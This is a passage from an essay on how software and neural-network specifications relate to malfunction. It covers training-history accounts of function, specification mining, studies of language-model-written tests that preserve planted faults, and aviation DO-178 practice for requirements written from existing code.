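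So training history can supply a function, and with it a notion of malfunction, but the function it supplies is the one that training rewarded. Suppose the training examples came from a simulator whose programmer had set the warning time at 25 seconds. Training then selected the circuit for warning at 25 seconds, and the circuit does so reliably. By the historical standard it is not malfunctioning, but the pilots who need 35 seconds still get their warning too late.

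Labels chosen by people cause the same problem. A classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, learns from examples that people have labelled. Buda and Primiero distinguish the intended rule, giving an item a label if the label is correct, from the procedure the system may actually follow, giving it the label that enough similar examples have. If the people who labelled a set of photographs relied on stereotypes about how girls look, the classifier will misjudge a girl who doesn't fit them. Buda and Primiero call that result incorrect even though the classifier has learned exactly the pattern in its examples.

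Training history may not even determine what training rewarded. Suppose that in every training flight the intruder approached at 432 miles per hour. Being less than 25 seconds away is then the same as being less than 3 miles away, so a circuit that measures only distance gets a perfect score. Later an intruder approaches at twice that speed, and the circuit responds at 3 miles, when the intruder is only 12.5 seconds away. The circuit has malfunctioned if training selected it for detecting short times, but not if training selected it for detecting short distances, and the training record fits both descriptions. Neander, as Floridi and colleagues mention, suggests using the lowest level of description that applies. Here that would probably mean distance, so the late warning would not count as a malfunction.

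Rapaport quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that evolution can be an algorithm, and can have produced human beings, without being an algorithm for producing them. In the same way, training can produce a mechanism without being a procedure for producing that mechanism.

Developers choose the scoring formula and the data, and sometimes what training rewards is what they want. A developer is also free to declare that the formula is the requirement. The formula would then be an independent specification because of that declaration, not because training used it. In practice, developers tend to treat the formula as a means to what they want, since they change the formula or the data and retrain when a network scores well but behaves badly.

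### Many goals behind one behaviour

A result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann limits how far analysts can work out the network's intended goal from its behaviour. Their 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, is about machines that try to learn people's preferences by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any system.

Call the system's behaviour its policy, π, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Explain the policy with a goal R, which scores actions, and a planner p, which turns a goal into a policy, perhaps badly. The pair fits if

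p(R) = π

The trouble is that many very different pairs fit. Take a network that advises a strong turn whenever less than 25 seconds remain:

| Goal | Planner | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Turn when less than 25 seconds remain | Does what the goal requires | Turn below 25 seconds |
| Turn when less than 35 seconds remain | Acts 10 seconds late | Turn below 25 seconds |
| Turn only when 25 seconds or more remain | Does the opposite of what the goal requires | Turn below 25 seconds |
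| None | Turns below 25 seconds whatever the goal | Turn below 25 seconds |

The network is flawless under the first account but has a dangerous fault under the second. Watching it in every possible situation would not show which account is right, because its behavior would fit both.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest account, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this does not work either. Measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Anyone who has p and R can compute π by applying one to the other, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself:

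K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the policy. But a trivial pair is never much more complex than π. One can always choose a goal that awards a point for doing whatever π does, together with a planner that collects as many points as possible. Writing this pair down takes π plus a fixed number of extra instructions, so its complexity is at most K(π) + c′. The trivial accounts are therefore always within a constant of the simplest possible one. A preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose the 35-second goal over them, even if the 35-second goal is the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs further assumptions about what the agent values or how it errs, and that observation of behaviour cannot provide them.

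Analysts who recover a mechanism have evidence beyond the network's behaviour. They might find that the network divides distance by closing speed and compares the result with 25, with no trace of a 35. Or they might find one part that triggers at 35 seconds and another that delays the advice by 10 seconds. Both mechanisms produce the same policy, but knowing which one is present would rule out some rows of the table as accounts of what the network computes.

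The description would not show which part is at fault, if any. The 10-second delay might be a defect that training failed to remove, or it might usefully prevent false alarms when another aircraft approaches briefly and then turns away. To call the 35 the goal and the delay an error, the analyst needs a separate view of what the network ought to do. The engineers of the Pentium faced a similar question with their division table, where the same small offset was right at some boundaries and wrong at another. If the mechanism contains only the number 25, the analyst can't tell from it whether the developers wanted 35. Knowledge of the mechanism can narrow down the goal that a network is pursuing, if it is pursuing one, but the goal that people had for it may not be reflected in the weights.

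### Adoption

A theory can become a specification if someone decides to treat it as one. Turner, borrowing a phrase from Wittgenstein, says that an empirical statement has then been "hardened into a rule". In his example, a software team interviews its clients, writes down a theory of what they need, and revises it whenever they object. Once the theory is stable, the team starts to build from it, and from then on any code that departs from it is wrong.

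In this example, the statement that becomes a rule is a theory of what the clients want. The clients corrected it in interviews first, so it contains information about their demands. A recovered mechanism is a theory of a program, and people have corrected it only against that program. People can make either theory a rule by the same kind of decision, but that decision does not add the kind of information that the interviews provided.

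Adoption can turn even a known flaw into a requirement. According to a story that Buda and Primiero repeat as lore, Google's early mail servers took more than five seconds to send a message. Gmail's developers first saw this as a malfunction, but then relabelled the "send" button as "unsend" for those five seconds so that people could change their minds. After that, a server that sent messages instantly would have violated the design.

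#### Baselines and reference implementations

A developer may have good reason to adopt a description of something that already exists, such as wanting to know when it changes. If analysts recover a rule from this year's network, the developer can adopt it as a baseline and check next year's network against it. The same check would expose tampering of the kind that troubled Primiero, provided the analysts recovered the rule before the tampering occurred. A difference shows only that something has changed. The change could be an improvement, so somebody has to examine it before deciding which version to keep. Automatically generated tests that freeze current behaviour need the same care.

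When many parties need to agree on a single answer, they can also declare one program the reference implementation and treat any other program that gives a different result as wrong. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Frederick Brooks, who accepted that an implementation can serve as a formal definition but thought this had formidable disadvantages. One is that a program always does something, even with input its makers never considered. Brooks recalled that when IBM made its System/360 computers imitate the older 1401, engineers found 30 side effects of supposedly invalid operations. Customers had come to rely on these side effects, so IBM had to treat them as part of the definition.

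The metre has a similar history. French surveyors meant it to be one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, but their figure came out about 0.2 millimetres short. From 1889 to 1960, a metal bar made to match the French standard defined the metre. During those years a ruler that differed from the bar was wrong, even though the bar kept the survey's error.

#### The Bun port

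A port is a rewrite of a program in another language or for another kind of machine, usually with the old program as the specification. A large recent example is the port of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used many copies of the AI model Claude to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral judge of how well the port went.

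The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner wanted a mechanical port with as few changes in behaviour as possible. He had Claude write a guide that matched Zig patterns with Rust patterns, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two more checked that it behaved like the Zig original and followed the guide, and a fourth made corrections. He then ran the process on the rest.

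Bun's existing tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run on the new version unchanged. They contain about a million checks. Early on, 972 test files failed; two days later, 23 did. By 14 May the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a news report on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, adds that the team neither deleted nor skipped any tests before merging the new code.

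The old program was the standard throughout. If the Rust version of a file behaved differently from the Zig version, Claude changed the Rust version. But Sumner did not want a perfect copy, because he undertook the port to fix the old Bun's frequent crashes and memory leaks. Many of its bugs came from using a piece of memory after releasing it, releasing it twice, or forgetting to release it. Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that causes the first two, and Rust releases most memory automatically.

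The old program governed most of the new one's behaviour, but the standard for handling memory was independent of Bun, since no program should use memory it has already released. Claude's reviewers also applied that standard to the new code. In one case, the Rust version gave memory to another component to close but then released it too early, so the other component would later have released it again. The code compiled, but a reviewer caught the error after seeing only the proposed change and an instruction to assume that the change was wrong.

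According to the Linux.org.ru report, the new version of Bun fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release and introduced 19 known regressions, which the developers say they have since repaired. The old and new programs disagreed in both groups. The team treated the old program as correct for the regressions and changed the new one to match, but it treated the new program as correct for the 128 bugs and kept the difference. Comparing the two programs could have revealed all of these disagreements, but someone needed an idea of what Bun ought to do to decide which program was right.

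### The conditions of a sound adoption

Adopting a description as a specification is a decision, so the first question is whether the person adopting it has the authority to do so. Analysts don't gain authority over a product by working out its mechanism. Sumner led the Bun project and could decide what its next version should do. Authority is less clear when several parties have a claim. Buda and Primiero mention iPhones whose owners have replaced Apple's software with an unauthorised version. Whether such a phone is working correctly depends on whether Apple's specification or the new one applies, and examining the phone won't settle that.

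The record should also say what the decision-maker reviewed and what they compared it with. Comparing the 25 seconds with measurements of how quickly pilots respond could have shown that the figure was too low, whereas confirming that the rule matches the network could not. This is one reason aviation authorities expect expert review when engineers write requirements from existing code.

The record then has to name the systems that the specification covers and the date from which it applies. The old Bun governed the port only for a time. Sumner planned to make the code look more like ordinary Rust once version 1.4 was out, so its resemblance to the Zig code was a temporary requirement. The behaviour was also moving away from the original. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* includes an announcement from late July 2026 that version 1.4 would fix over 3,000 issues in version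 1.3. After that many deliberate changes, a difference from the old program is no longer much evidence, on its own, of which one is wrong.

For the collision-avoidance network, a usable record might read: "From release 5, the network shall advise a strong turn when the estimated time to collision falls below 25 seconds. The chief safety engineer approved this rule on 3 March, after comparing it with pilots' response times in 400 simulator trials. It does not apply to release 4." If release 6 waits until 20 seconds to advise the turn, the error is in release 6, not in the description.

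The rule can't provide the same kind of check on release 4, the network it came from, because even before anyone adopted the rule, release 4 was certain to pass it. Any new evidence about release 4 comes from the 400 simulator trials, and the engineers would have had that evidence even if nobody had signed anything.

A check against an adopted description can carry existing evidence over to a successor. Suppose an engineer is 70% confident that an old program meets its real requirement, and a thorough check shows that the new program behaves identically. She should then be 70% confident in the new program, because it is right and wrong in the same cases as the old one. If ten years of closely monitored service had raised her confidence in the old program to 95%, she should be 95% confident in the new one. This is a good reason to port a well-tried program faithfully instead of starting again,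 but the check never makes the new program more trustworthy than the old one was.

Adoption does make the original right when a requirement is purely a matter of choice, such as the order of the fields in a file or whether an email should wait five seconds before it leaves. If the person entitled to choose decides that she wants the existing behaviour, the system meets the requirement from that moment, because the requirement is whatever she decides. The chief safety engineer can also decide which warning time for pilots the next release must use, but whether that time is long enough depends on how quickly a pilot can react.

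## Which faults can be found without an independent specification

If a program crashes whenever someone opens a file, nobody needs a requirements document to call that a fault. Programmers also find many bugs with tools that have no information about what a particular program is for. These tools seem to contradict the argument that checking a system against itself reveals nothing about its quality, but whether they do depends on where each tool gets its standard for what counts as a fault.

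### The oracle problem

A computer can generate a million test inputs in seconds, but someone still has to know what the program should do with each one. Software testers call this the oracle problem. It is mild for a leap-year program, because anyone can look up a year in a calendar, but severe for a weather model, which people run because they don't know the answer.

Some oracles require less knowledge than others. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tests written by language models, lists oracles that check for an exact output, an exception (an error that interrupts the program), a relation between several runs, or a safety property. To state the exact output, a tester has to know what the program is for.

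Recognizing a crash as a fault requires almost no knowledge of what the program should do. Konstantinou and colleagues call crashes and memory violations "zero-level" oracles, and note that older test generators can detect little else without human help. Fuzzing, which runs a program on random or malformed inputs, relies heavily on these oracles. But a program can give wrong answers for years without crashing. For example, a leap-year program can wrongly give 2100 a 29 February and still run normally.

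Testers can detect a wrong answer without knowing the right one by checking a relation that should hold between outputs, called a metamorphic relation. For example, shuffling a list of numbers before sorting it should not change the result. For the collision-avoidance network, a tester might move the intruder from the left side to the right and expect the advised turn to switch sides too. If it doesn't, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

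That last step is valid only if left and right should be treated alike, which isn't always true in aviation. When two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both pilots to turn right. The tester needs to know this before she relies on the relation, so she is using a small piece of independent specification.

A relation can expose more faults when it constrains the answer more tightly. Checking that the quotient times the divisor equals the dividend nearly determines the quotient, which is why this check exposed the Pentium's errors. The Gregorian calendar provides a much looser relation. It repeats every 400 years, so a correct leap-year program must give the same answer for years 400 years apart. A program that tests only for divisibility by 4 always satisfies this relation, but is still wrong about 2100. Likewise, a network that warns pilots ten seconds too late can pass a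 symmetry check if it is equally late on both sides.

### Contradictions in the code

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues looked for bugs in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD without first learning the systems' rules. Those rules were mostly unwritten, and Linux had millions of lines of code by hundreds or thousands of developers. The researchers treated each piece of code as evidence of what its programmer believed, and looked for beliefs that conflicted.

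One of their examples comes from a Linux device driver. Slightly shortened, it reads:

    if (card == NULL) {
        printk("capidrv-%d: ...", card->contrnr);
    }

Here `card` is a pointer, a variable that holds the memory address of some data. A null pointer holds no valid address, and a program that tries to read data through one usually crashes. The first line checks whether `card` is null. If it is, the second line tries to print an error message containing a number read through `card`, which crashes the system. The programmer who wrote the check thought `card` might be null, but the second line works only if it isn't.

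Engler and colleagues searched version 2.4.7 of Linux for three kinds of contradictory or redundant code:

| Pattern | Bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The code finds that a pointer is null, then uses it | 79 | 26 |
| The code uses a pointer, then checks whether it is null | 102 | 4 |
| The code checks a pointer whose status is already settled | 24 | 10 |

The researchers classified these results themselves and acknowledged that, as outsiders to both projects, they could misread the code. They reported nearly all the bugs to the main developers, and many reports led to immediate fixes.

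A contradiction in code can show that something is wrong without showing which part. If code uses a pointer and checks it for null three lines later, either the check is pointless or the earlier use is dangerous. To choose between deleting the check and moving it before the use, someone has to find out whether the pointer can be null when it is used.

The tool found these real faults without a specification of Linux. However, the rule against using null pointers came from outside Linux and applies to any C program that is meant to keep running. The tool took only the particulars from the code, such as which pointers a programmer thought might be null. It was therefore comparing Linux with an outside rule as well as with itself, so one should expect a likelihood ratio above 1.

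### Rules inferred from usual practice

Other rules are specific to one system. Many programs use locks to stop two parts from changing the same data at once. A program that changes shared data without holding the right lock may corrupt it, but there is often no record of which lock protects which data.

Specification mining tries to recover such rules from code or from records of programs running. The name comes from *Mining Specifications*, a 2002 paper in which Glenn Ammons, Rastislav Bodík and James Larus inferred rules for using a software interface from the way existing programs used it. Engler and colleagues had already done something similar the year before. They started with a template, such as "lock L protects variable V", and tried it on every plausible pair. For each pair they counted n, the number of times the code used the variable, and e, the number of times it held the lock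 while doing so. They then calculated a score:

z = (e/n − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

The score z is high when a rule has many examples and few exceptions. If the code holds the lock in 999 uses out of 1,000, z is about 10.4, and the one exception goes near the top of the list of suspected bugs. The score is 0 for 9 uses out of 10 and −1 for 3 out of 4. A person reads the list from the top and stops when false alarms become too frequent.

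The same method can find functions whose results programmers normally check for failure. It found 195 places across Linux 2.4.1 and OpenBSD 2.8 where the code used a result without checking it, with 37 false alarms.

It also led the researchers to a kind of error they had never thought of. The Linux function `seg_alloc` signals failure by returning an error number encoded as a pointer, which callers have to recognise with a special test. One caller checked for null instead, so on failure it would have treated the error number as a valid address and overwritten whatever was stored there. The researchers found this because the checker raised a puzzling false alarm about a caller that did use the special test.

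#### The assumption that most code is right

The scoring works only if the usual practice is correct. Engler and colleagues write that "programmers are usually right," and that if this were false, there would be bigger problems than a few locking bugs.

The assumption is most plausible when programmers make their mistakes separately. Suppose ten programmers each write one piece of code that needs a certain lock, and each has a 10% chance of forgetting it. The chance that more than half of them forget is about 1 in 7,000, so the majority is very reliable. But if nine of them copy the tenth, the chance that the majority is wrong rises to 1 in 10.

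Copying was common in the code that Engler and colleagues examined. The same failure to release a lock appeared in five device drivers, and the same use of memory after it was freed appeared in seven places. The checkers still caught these errors because the correct practice was more common elsewhere.

When most parts of a neural network agree, that is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among ten separate programmers would be. One training process shapes all the parts, using the same data and objective, so their agreement is more like that of copies. This is a reason to be cautious about using a network's typical activation patterns as its specification.

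### What escapes

If programmers make the same mistake in nine places out of ten, a tool that treats the most common usage as correct will flag the one correct place. Something similar happened in a commercial system that Engler and colleagues examined. An early version of a function called `GetFrame` could fail, so callers checked for failure. The function later changed so that it never returned to its caller, but nobody updated the old checks, and programmers copied them into new code as the proper way to call it. The researchers noticed because some callers included the check and others did not, but the code would have looked consistent if every caller had included it.

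The 25-second rule in the collision-avoidance network is a fault of this kind. The network applies it in every encounter, so there is no unusual case to investigate.

A missing function is just as hard to detect. A tool can find a path through a program that never releases a lock by comparing it with paths that do. If nobody wrote code to handle a particular hazard, the tool has nothing to compare. Flight-control software that always relies on a single sensor, as MCAS did, can be consistent throughout, so comparing its parts may not reveal that a cross-check between sensors is missing.

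The opposite problem arises when someone intended the exception. In 1700 Sweden began changing from the Julian calendar to the Gregorian one, planning to skip all eleven leap days from 1700 to 1740. It skipped the first but kept those of 1704 and 1708 by mistake, which left it out of step with both calendars. The king then abandoned the plan and returned to the Julian calendar by adding an extra leap day in 1712, so February had 30 days that year.

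A tool that inferred the length of February from other years would report 30 February 1712 as an error, and an engineer who accepted the report might delete a genuine date from a database of Swedish births. The tool would not flag 29 February in 1704 or 1708, although Sweden had planned to omit those days. To tell which dates were mistakes, the engineer would need the plan itself or the later order to abandon it.

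Programmers leave deliberate exceptions too. Linux contains code that stops the machine when it detects a condition that should be impossible. This code caused hundreds of false alarms until the researchers told their tool to ignore it. They identified many deliberate exceptions from names, such as a `panic` function or a variable called `from_user`, and called these clues "latent specifications". Like the name "julian_leap", they are useful because a programmer recorded their intentions in the code.

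### Specifications from program runs

A tool can infer rules about a program from the values it records while the program runs, instead of from the code. *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2002) tested how accurate such rules are.

Nimmer and Ernst used the tool Daikon, which begins with a large set of possible rules, such as that a variable is never null or that one number never exceeds another. Daikon discards a rule as soon as a run of the program violates it, and reports the remaining rules that are unlikely to be coincidences. Nimmer and Ernst then tried to prove the reported rules with ESC/Java, a tool that examines code without running it. The same proof had to rule out certain run-time errors, such as using a null pointer or reading past the end of an array.

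Across 11 Java programs, ESC/Java proved 530 of the reported rules and failed to prove 24. Nimmer and Ernst had to supply another 55 that the proof needed but Daikon had missed. This gives two scores:

precision = 530 / (530 + 24) = 0.96

recall = 530 / (530 + 55) = 0.91

These results are impressive for rules inferred from fairly small sets of test runs. Most of the 24 unproved rules were true, but ESC/Java was too limited to prove them. The scores don't measure whether the programs did what their programmers wanted. Nimmer and Ernst say that no checker can assess how well the specifications "reflect programmer intent". A similar tool could infer the divisible-by-4 rule from the leap-year program and prove that the program always follows it, which would count towards a perfect score.

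The rules Daikon inferred helped people find two real faults. One was in Vector, a list class in Java's standard library. Daikon reported that the lists passed to a function for printing them never contained a null element. This was a fact about the test runs, but it drew attention to lists that do contain one, and the function failed on those. The other fault was in a textbook stack, a structure in which the last item added is the first removed. The researchers expected Daikon to report that unused slots were always empty. It didn't, because the operation that empties the whole stack left the old items behind, although the operation that removes one item cleared its slot.

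In both cases, a reader found the fault by comparing the rule with their own expectations. Aviation engineers find some faults the same way when they write requirements from existing code. The clue to the fault in the stack was a missing rule, which only someone who expected that rule could notice.

### Tests that language models write from code

Language models are trained on a vast amount of software, so a model might be able to supply the reader's expectation of what the code should do. Evidence so far indicates that models often do this badly once they have been given the code.

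Konstantinou and colleagues found that the models they studied mostly wrote tests that followed the implementation. They also showed each model some code and an assertion, a statement of the result that a test expects, and asked whether the assertion was correct. They planted small faults in the code but left the correct assertions unchanged, so a judge who went by the intended behaviour would give the same answer with or without the faults.

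A small fault in the code made the models reject some correct assertions, even when the prompt included the documentation and the full class (the unit of code that contains the function). GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions alongside correct code and 47% alongside faulty code. The rate fell from 55% to 39% for DeepSeek V3, and from 81% to 72% for Codestral, a model specialised for code. The models also rejected many correct assertions when the code was correct, so they were weak at this task even without a fault.

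The follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect on finding faults. Five models wrote programs for tasks from three standard collections of Python problems. The researchers kept only programs that gave wrong answers, and left out the easiest faults, which caused more than half of the reference tests to fail. Each model wrote tests either in a fresh session from the task description alone, or in the same conversation in which it had apparently just written the faulty program. The detection rate was 25% in the fresh session and about 14% in the same conversation.

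A comparison of prompts suggests that the models paid more attention to the faulty code than to the statement of what it should do. When they could see the code, adding the task description raised the detection rate by only about 2 percentage points. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not remove the effect. With the self-check, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but found fewer faults.

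Tests written from the description were often less likely to trigger the faulty behaviour than tests written after the code. They still detected more faults, which suggests that their expected results were more often correct. When the model wrote tests after the code, it could choose an input that triggered the fault and then record the wrong answer as the expected one.

On one of the three collections, the researchers replaced the task descriptions with deliberately incomplete or imprecise versions. Tests based on these versions still found more faults than tests based on both the original descriptions and the code. The tasks were short exercises whose purpose is easy to guess, so a vague description of a large industrial program may help less.

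Separating the two steps doesn't help if the description comes from the code. Liang and colleagues point out that a model that writes tests from documentation alone still depends on the faulty program if the documentation was generated from it. They give the example of a function that should return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. If the function reorders the original, a test based on its behaviour may require it to do so.

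### How generated tests preserve faults

Charoosaei and colleagues examined this danger in the 145 changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas described earlier. They planted 60,780 small faults, such as a reversed comparison or an altered constant, and discarded the 24,630 that the projects' own tests caught. They also discarded faults that might not change the program's behaviour, which were those where a language model, given the code with and without the fault, failed in eight attempts to write a test that told the two apart. This left 17,538 faults.

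Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code before each change and the faulty code after it. It wrote a test for the changed lines, ran it on the faulty code, and had up to six turns to revise it until it passed. The researchers also kept tests that still failed after the last turn. The 16,416 resulting tests fell into four groups:

| Faulty code | Correct code | What the test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
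| Pass | Fail | Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fail | Pass | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Pass | Pass | Misses the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fail | Fail | Is itself wrong or unusable | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In 92 of the 145 changes, at least one planted fault led to a test that enforced it. Between 37% and 57% of the enforcing tests, depending on the project, expected an exception. An unexpected exception is normally one of the easiest signs of a fault to spot, but here the model had often treated it as the intended result. Even excluding these tests, there were 2.6 to 4.3 times as many enforcing tests as revealing ones.

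The method probably exaggerates this gap. Having to revise a test until it passes on faulty code pushes the model towards accepting the fault, and the only tests counted as revealing are those that still fail after all six turns. Nobody knows how many first drafts would have revealed a fault. But revision cannot fully explain the gap, because *On the risk of coding before testing* let the models repair only compilation errors, and they still found fewer faults when they saw the code.

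Another limitation is that the planted faults were simple and may not resemble the mistakes programmers really make. The researchers also kept only faults that a language model could detect when it had the correct version for comparison. That may make tests that reveal a fault look more common than they would be with real faults. They tried only one fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better.

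The researchers followed 2,480 pairs, each consisting of a fault and a test enforcing it, through later code changes. The generated test began to detect the fault in only seven pairs. All seven were in pandas, where the fault happened to trigger an error in rewritten code. The projects' own tests eventually caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy pairs, but only 8% of the pandas pairs and 6% of the Qiskit pairs.

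A project may also collect many such faults. To simulate this, Charoosaei and colleagues moved through each project's history and added one randomly chosen fault at a time, together with the test that enforced it. They called this a deliberately adverse stress test rather than a model of normal development. By the end of a SciPy simulation, the code contained 13 planted faults on average, and tests still enforced 12 of them. Across the three projects, tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the planted faults. The faults seldom interfered with one another. In 44,974 runs, other faults made a test stop accepting its own fault only 55 times. The projects' own tests could be shown to catch only 14% to 30% of the accumulated faults individually.

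When a developer repairs a fault that a generated test treats as correct behaviour, the test fails, just as a good test does when someone breaks working code. A team that had deliberately adopted the old behaviour as a baseline would have a record of that decision. Without one, the developer has to work out whether the repair or the test is wrong, and can't do so from the old code because the model wrote the test from it.

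## How aviation authorities treat requirements written from existing code

A company that wants to put software on an airliner has to show the authorities its requirements, design and test records as well as the code. Plenty of useful software lacks these documents. The programmers may have worked informally or built a prototype that became the product, and open-source libraries often consist of little besides code. The company can write the missing requirements from the code. Aviation's main software standard has allowed this since 1992, but the authorities expect more than a match between the code and the requirements.

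### Two layers of requirements

Most developers of aircraft software follow DO-178, a standard that RTCA publishes in the United States and EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-12. Version B dates from December 1992 and version C from December 2011. A safety assessment gives each piece of software a level according to how serious its failure would be, with Level A the most demanding.

DO-178 divides software requirements into two layers, both below the requirements for the whole system, such as a braking system or an autopilot. High-level requirements express "the intended behavior of the software at its boundaries to the system", according to George Romanski, president of the certification company Verocel, in Wong's interview *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code.

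Going from one layer to another is harder than it looks. *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016) gives an example about reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing. The system requirement is to block reverse thrust when there is no weight on the wheels. The high-level software requirement is to set a signal called REVERSE THRUST to TRUE when a particular bit in memory is 0.

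An engineer can't tell whether the second statement satisfies the first without knowing what the signal and the bit mean. TRUE might block reverse thrust or allow it, and 0 might mean that the wheels are carrying weight or that they aren't. If someone copied the second statement from the code, the code would always match it, even if the software blocked reverse thrust on the runway and allowed it in the air.

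### Permission to work backwards

Section 12.1.4 of DO-178B, which covers bringing older software up to the standard, lets developers use reverse engineering to regenerate missing or inadequate life-cycle data. This data includes the requirements, designs, test records and other documents that accompany code. DO-178B defines reverse engineering as extracting design information from source code (Rierson and Lingberg, 2003, *Reverse engineering of software life cycle data in certification projects*). DO-178C defines it more broadly as developing higher-level software data from existing software data, which also covers writing high-level requirements from low-level ones.

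Section 5.2.1a of DO-178B also seems to rule this out. It calls for developers to derive the low-level requirements from the high-level ones, which is impossible for anyone who starts with the code. Romanski and colleagues point out this conflict, but they also note that the verification sections mostly don't depend on the order of work. Those sections involve checking whether the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, whichever came first.

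The 1992 provision still has a successor in section 12.1.4 of DO-178C. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts DO-178C as one way to satisfy the regulations. Software developed to Level 2 of the older DO-178A can be used at Levels B, C and D, but a company must upgrade it under section 12.1.4 before using it at Level A. The FAA has aligned the circular as far as practicable with the equivalent document from the European aviation regulator, EASA.

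Projects that take this route can face closer scrutiny. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order to its own staff, lists section 12 issues among the factors that determine how many reviews a project gets and what they cover.

### The objections in CAST-18

By 2003 companies were proposing reverse engineering in many forms, and authorities had to judge each proposal separately. In June of that year the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of regulators, set out its concerns in a position paper, CAST-18. According to the FAA's CAST page, such papers were neither policy nor guidance. The group has been inactive since October 2016, and the FAA has removed its links to the papers. Romanski and colleagues list CAST-18's concerns and answer each one.

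Several concerns involve knowledge that the code may not contain. The original developers may be unavailable, and no document may record why they made a particular choice. Analysts may then write a requirement for code without knowing its purpose. The product may also lack a safety function that the aircraft needs. Other concerns involve the documents. The high-level requirements may follow the code so closely that they add nothing, or engineers may be unable to connect them with the aircraft's requirements. Another concern is that authorities may learn about the reverse engineering only after most of the work is done.

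Romanski and colleagues reply that reviewers of the system requirements and high-level requirements should notice any missing safety functions. This is a good answer only if somebody wrote the system requirements independently, because system requirements that also came from the code would not mention the missing functions either.

Writing requirements from existing code can hide code that should have been removed. Programmers often add instructions that record internal values while they hunt for a bug, and sometimes forget to remove them. In a conventional project, a reviewer finds that no requirement calls for these instructions and has them taken out. But an analyst who writes a requirement for everything in the code will write one for these instructions too. Romanski and colleagues warn that the instructions then no longer look like dead code, and tests will confirm that they meet the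 new requirement.

Rierson and Lingberg objected in the same year to developers who treated reverse engineering only as a way to produce paperwork. They argued that it must generate the missing documents and also assure that the software functions "as intended and required by the system".

### The framework in the 2016 report

In 2009 the FAA hired Verocel and another company, CSI, to study the practice of writing requirements from existing code. Verocel's announcement of the contract (2009) quoted CSI's chief scientist, Mike DeWalt, who complained that people misunderstood the existing guidance and applied it unevenly. The contract led to a 2016 report by Romanski and colleagues, which recommends a procedure but is not FAA policy.

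Romanski and colleagues define reverse engineering by where the information comes from, not by when the documents are written. People who write requirements after the code is finished, but can't see it, are not reverse engineering. So a requirement can be written after a program and still be independent of it. If the project's records don't show who had access to what, Romanski and colleagues recommend assuming that some reverse engineering took place.

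For requirements that analysts do write from code, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers store an exact, numbered version of the code, so that everybody works from the same one.
2. They check the code on its own for internal consistency and compliance with a coding standard.
3. Analysts write low-level requirements from the code and any other documents they have. They link each requirement to the code it describes and report any problems they notice.
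4. Reviewers check the requirements for consistency and then compare them with the code.
5. Analysts and reviewers do the same one layer up, to produce high-level requirements.
6. Experts compare the high-level requirements with what the system is supposed to do.

Comparing one layer with the next can show that the requirements represent the code faithfully. Romanski and colleagues, whose business is writing requirements from code, state that this comparison cannot show whether all the required functions are present, or whether the functions present are desired or correct. This is also the conclusion of the circularity argument.

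In a conventional project, a programmer receives requirements that everyone assumes are correct, so if the code disagrees with them, she changes the code. An analyst who receives only the source code of a mathematics library may not know whether its functions work properly, or even which functions it is meant to provide. If the requirements she writes from it disagree with the code, either could be wrong, and both could be wrong even if they agree.

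#### The subject matter expert

The missing information has to come from a subject matter expert who knows how the finished product is required to behave. Conventional projects have such experts too, but their knowledge goes into the requirements at the start, so the role needs no name. For reverse engineering projects, Romanski and colleagues want the company to identify its experts to the authorities and describe their role in the plans. The experts can draw on independently written system requirements, the specification of a similar product, or their own understanding of the field. A complex system usually needs a team of experts.

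Suppose a program handles red and green signals, and somebody later adds amber to the interface document's list of colours the program may receive. An analyst who looks only at the code will write requirements for red and green, but she can find the omission by reading the interface document. If that document also lists only red and green, even though the crew needs a caution signal between a warning and an all-clear, then the code, requirements and interface document all match, and only someone who knows about cockpit warnings can see that amber is missing.

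The value of such a review depends on who the expert is. Romanski and colleagues allow the original programmer to serve as the expert on the source code, which makes sense for explaining an obscure passage. However, a programmer who misunderstood the job when writing the code may misunderstand it again when reviewing the requirements, which is a good reason to have a separate expert on the aircraft.

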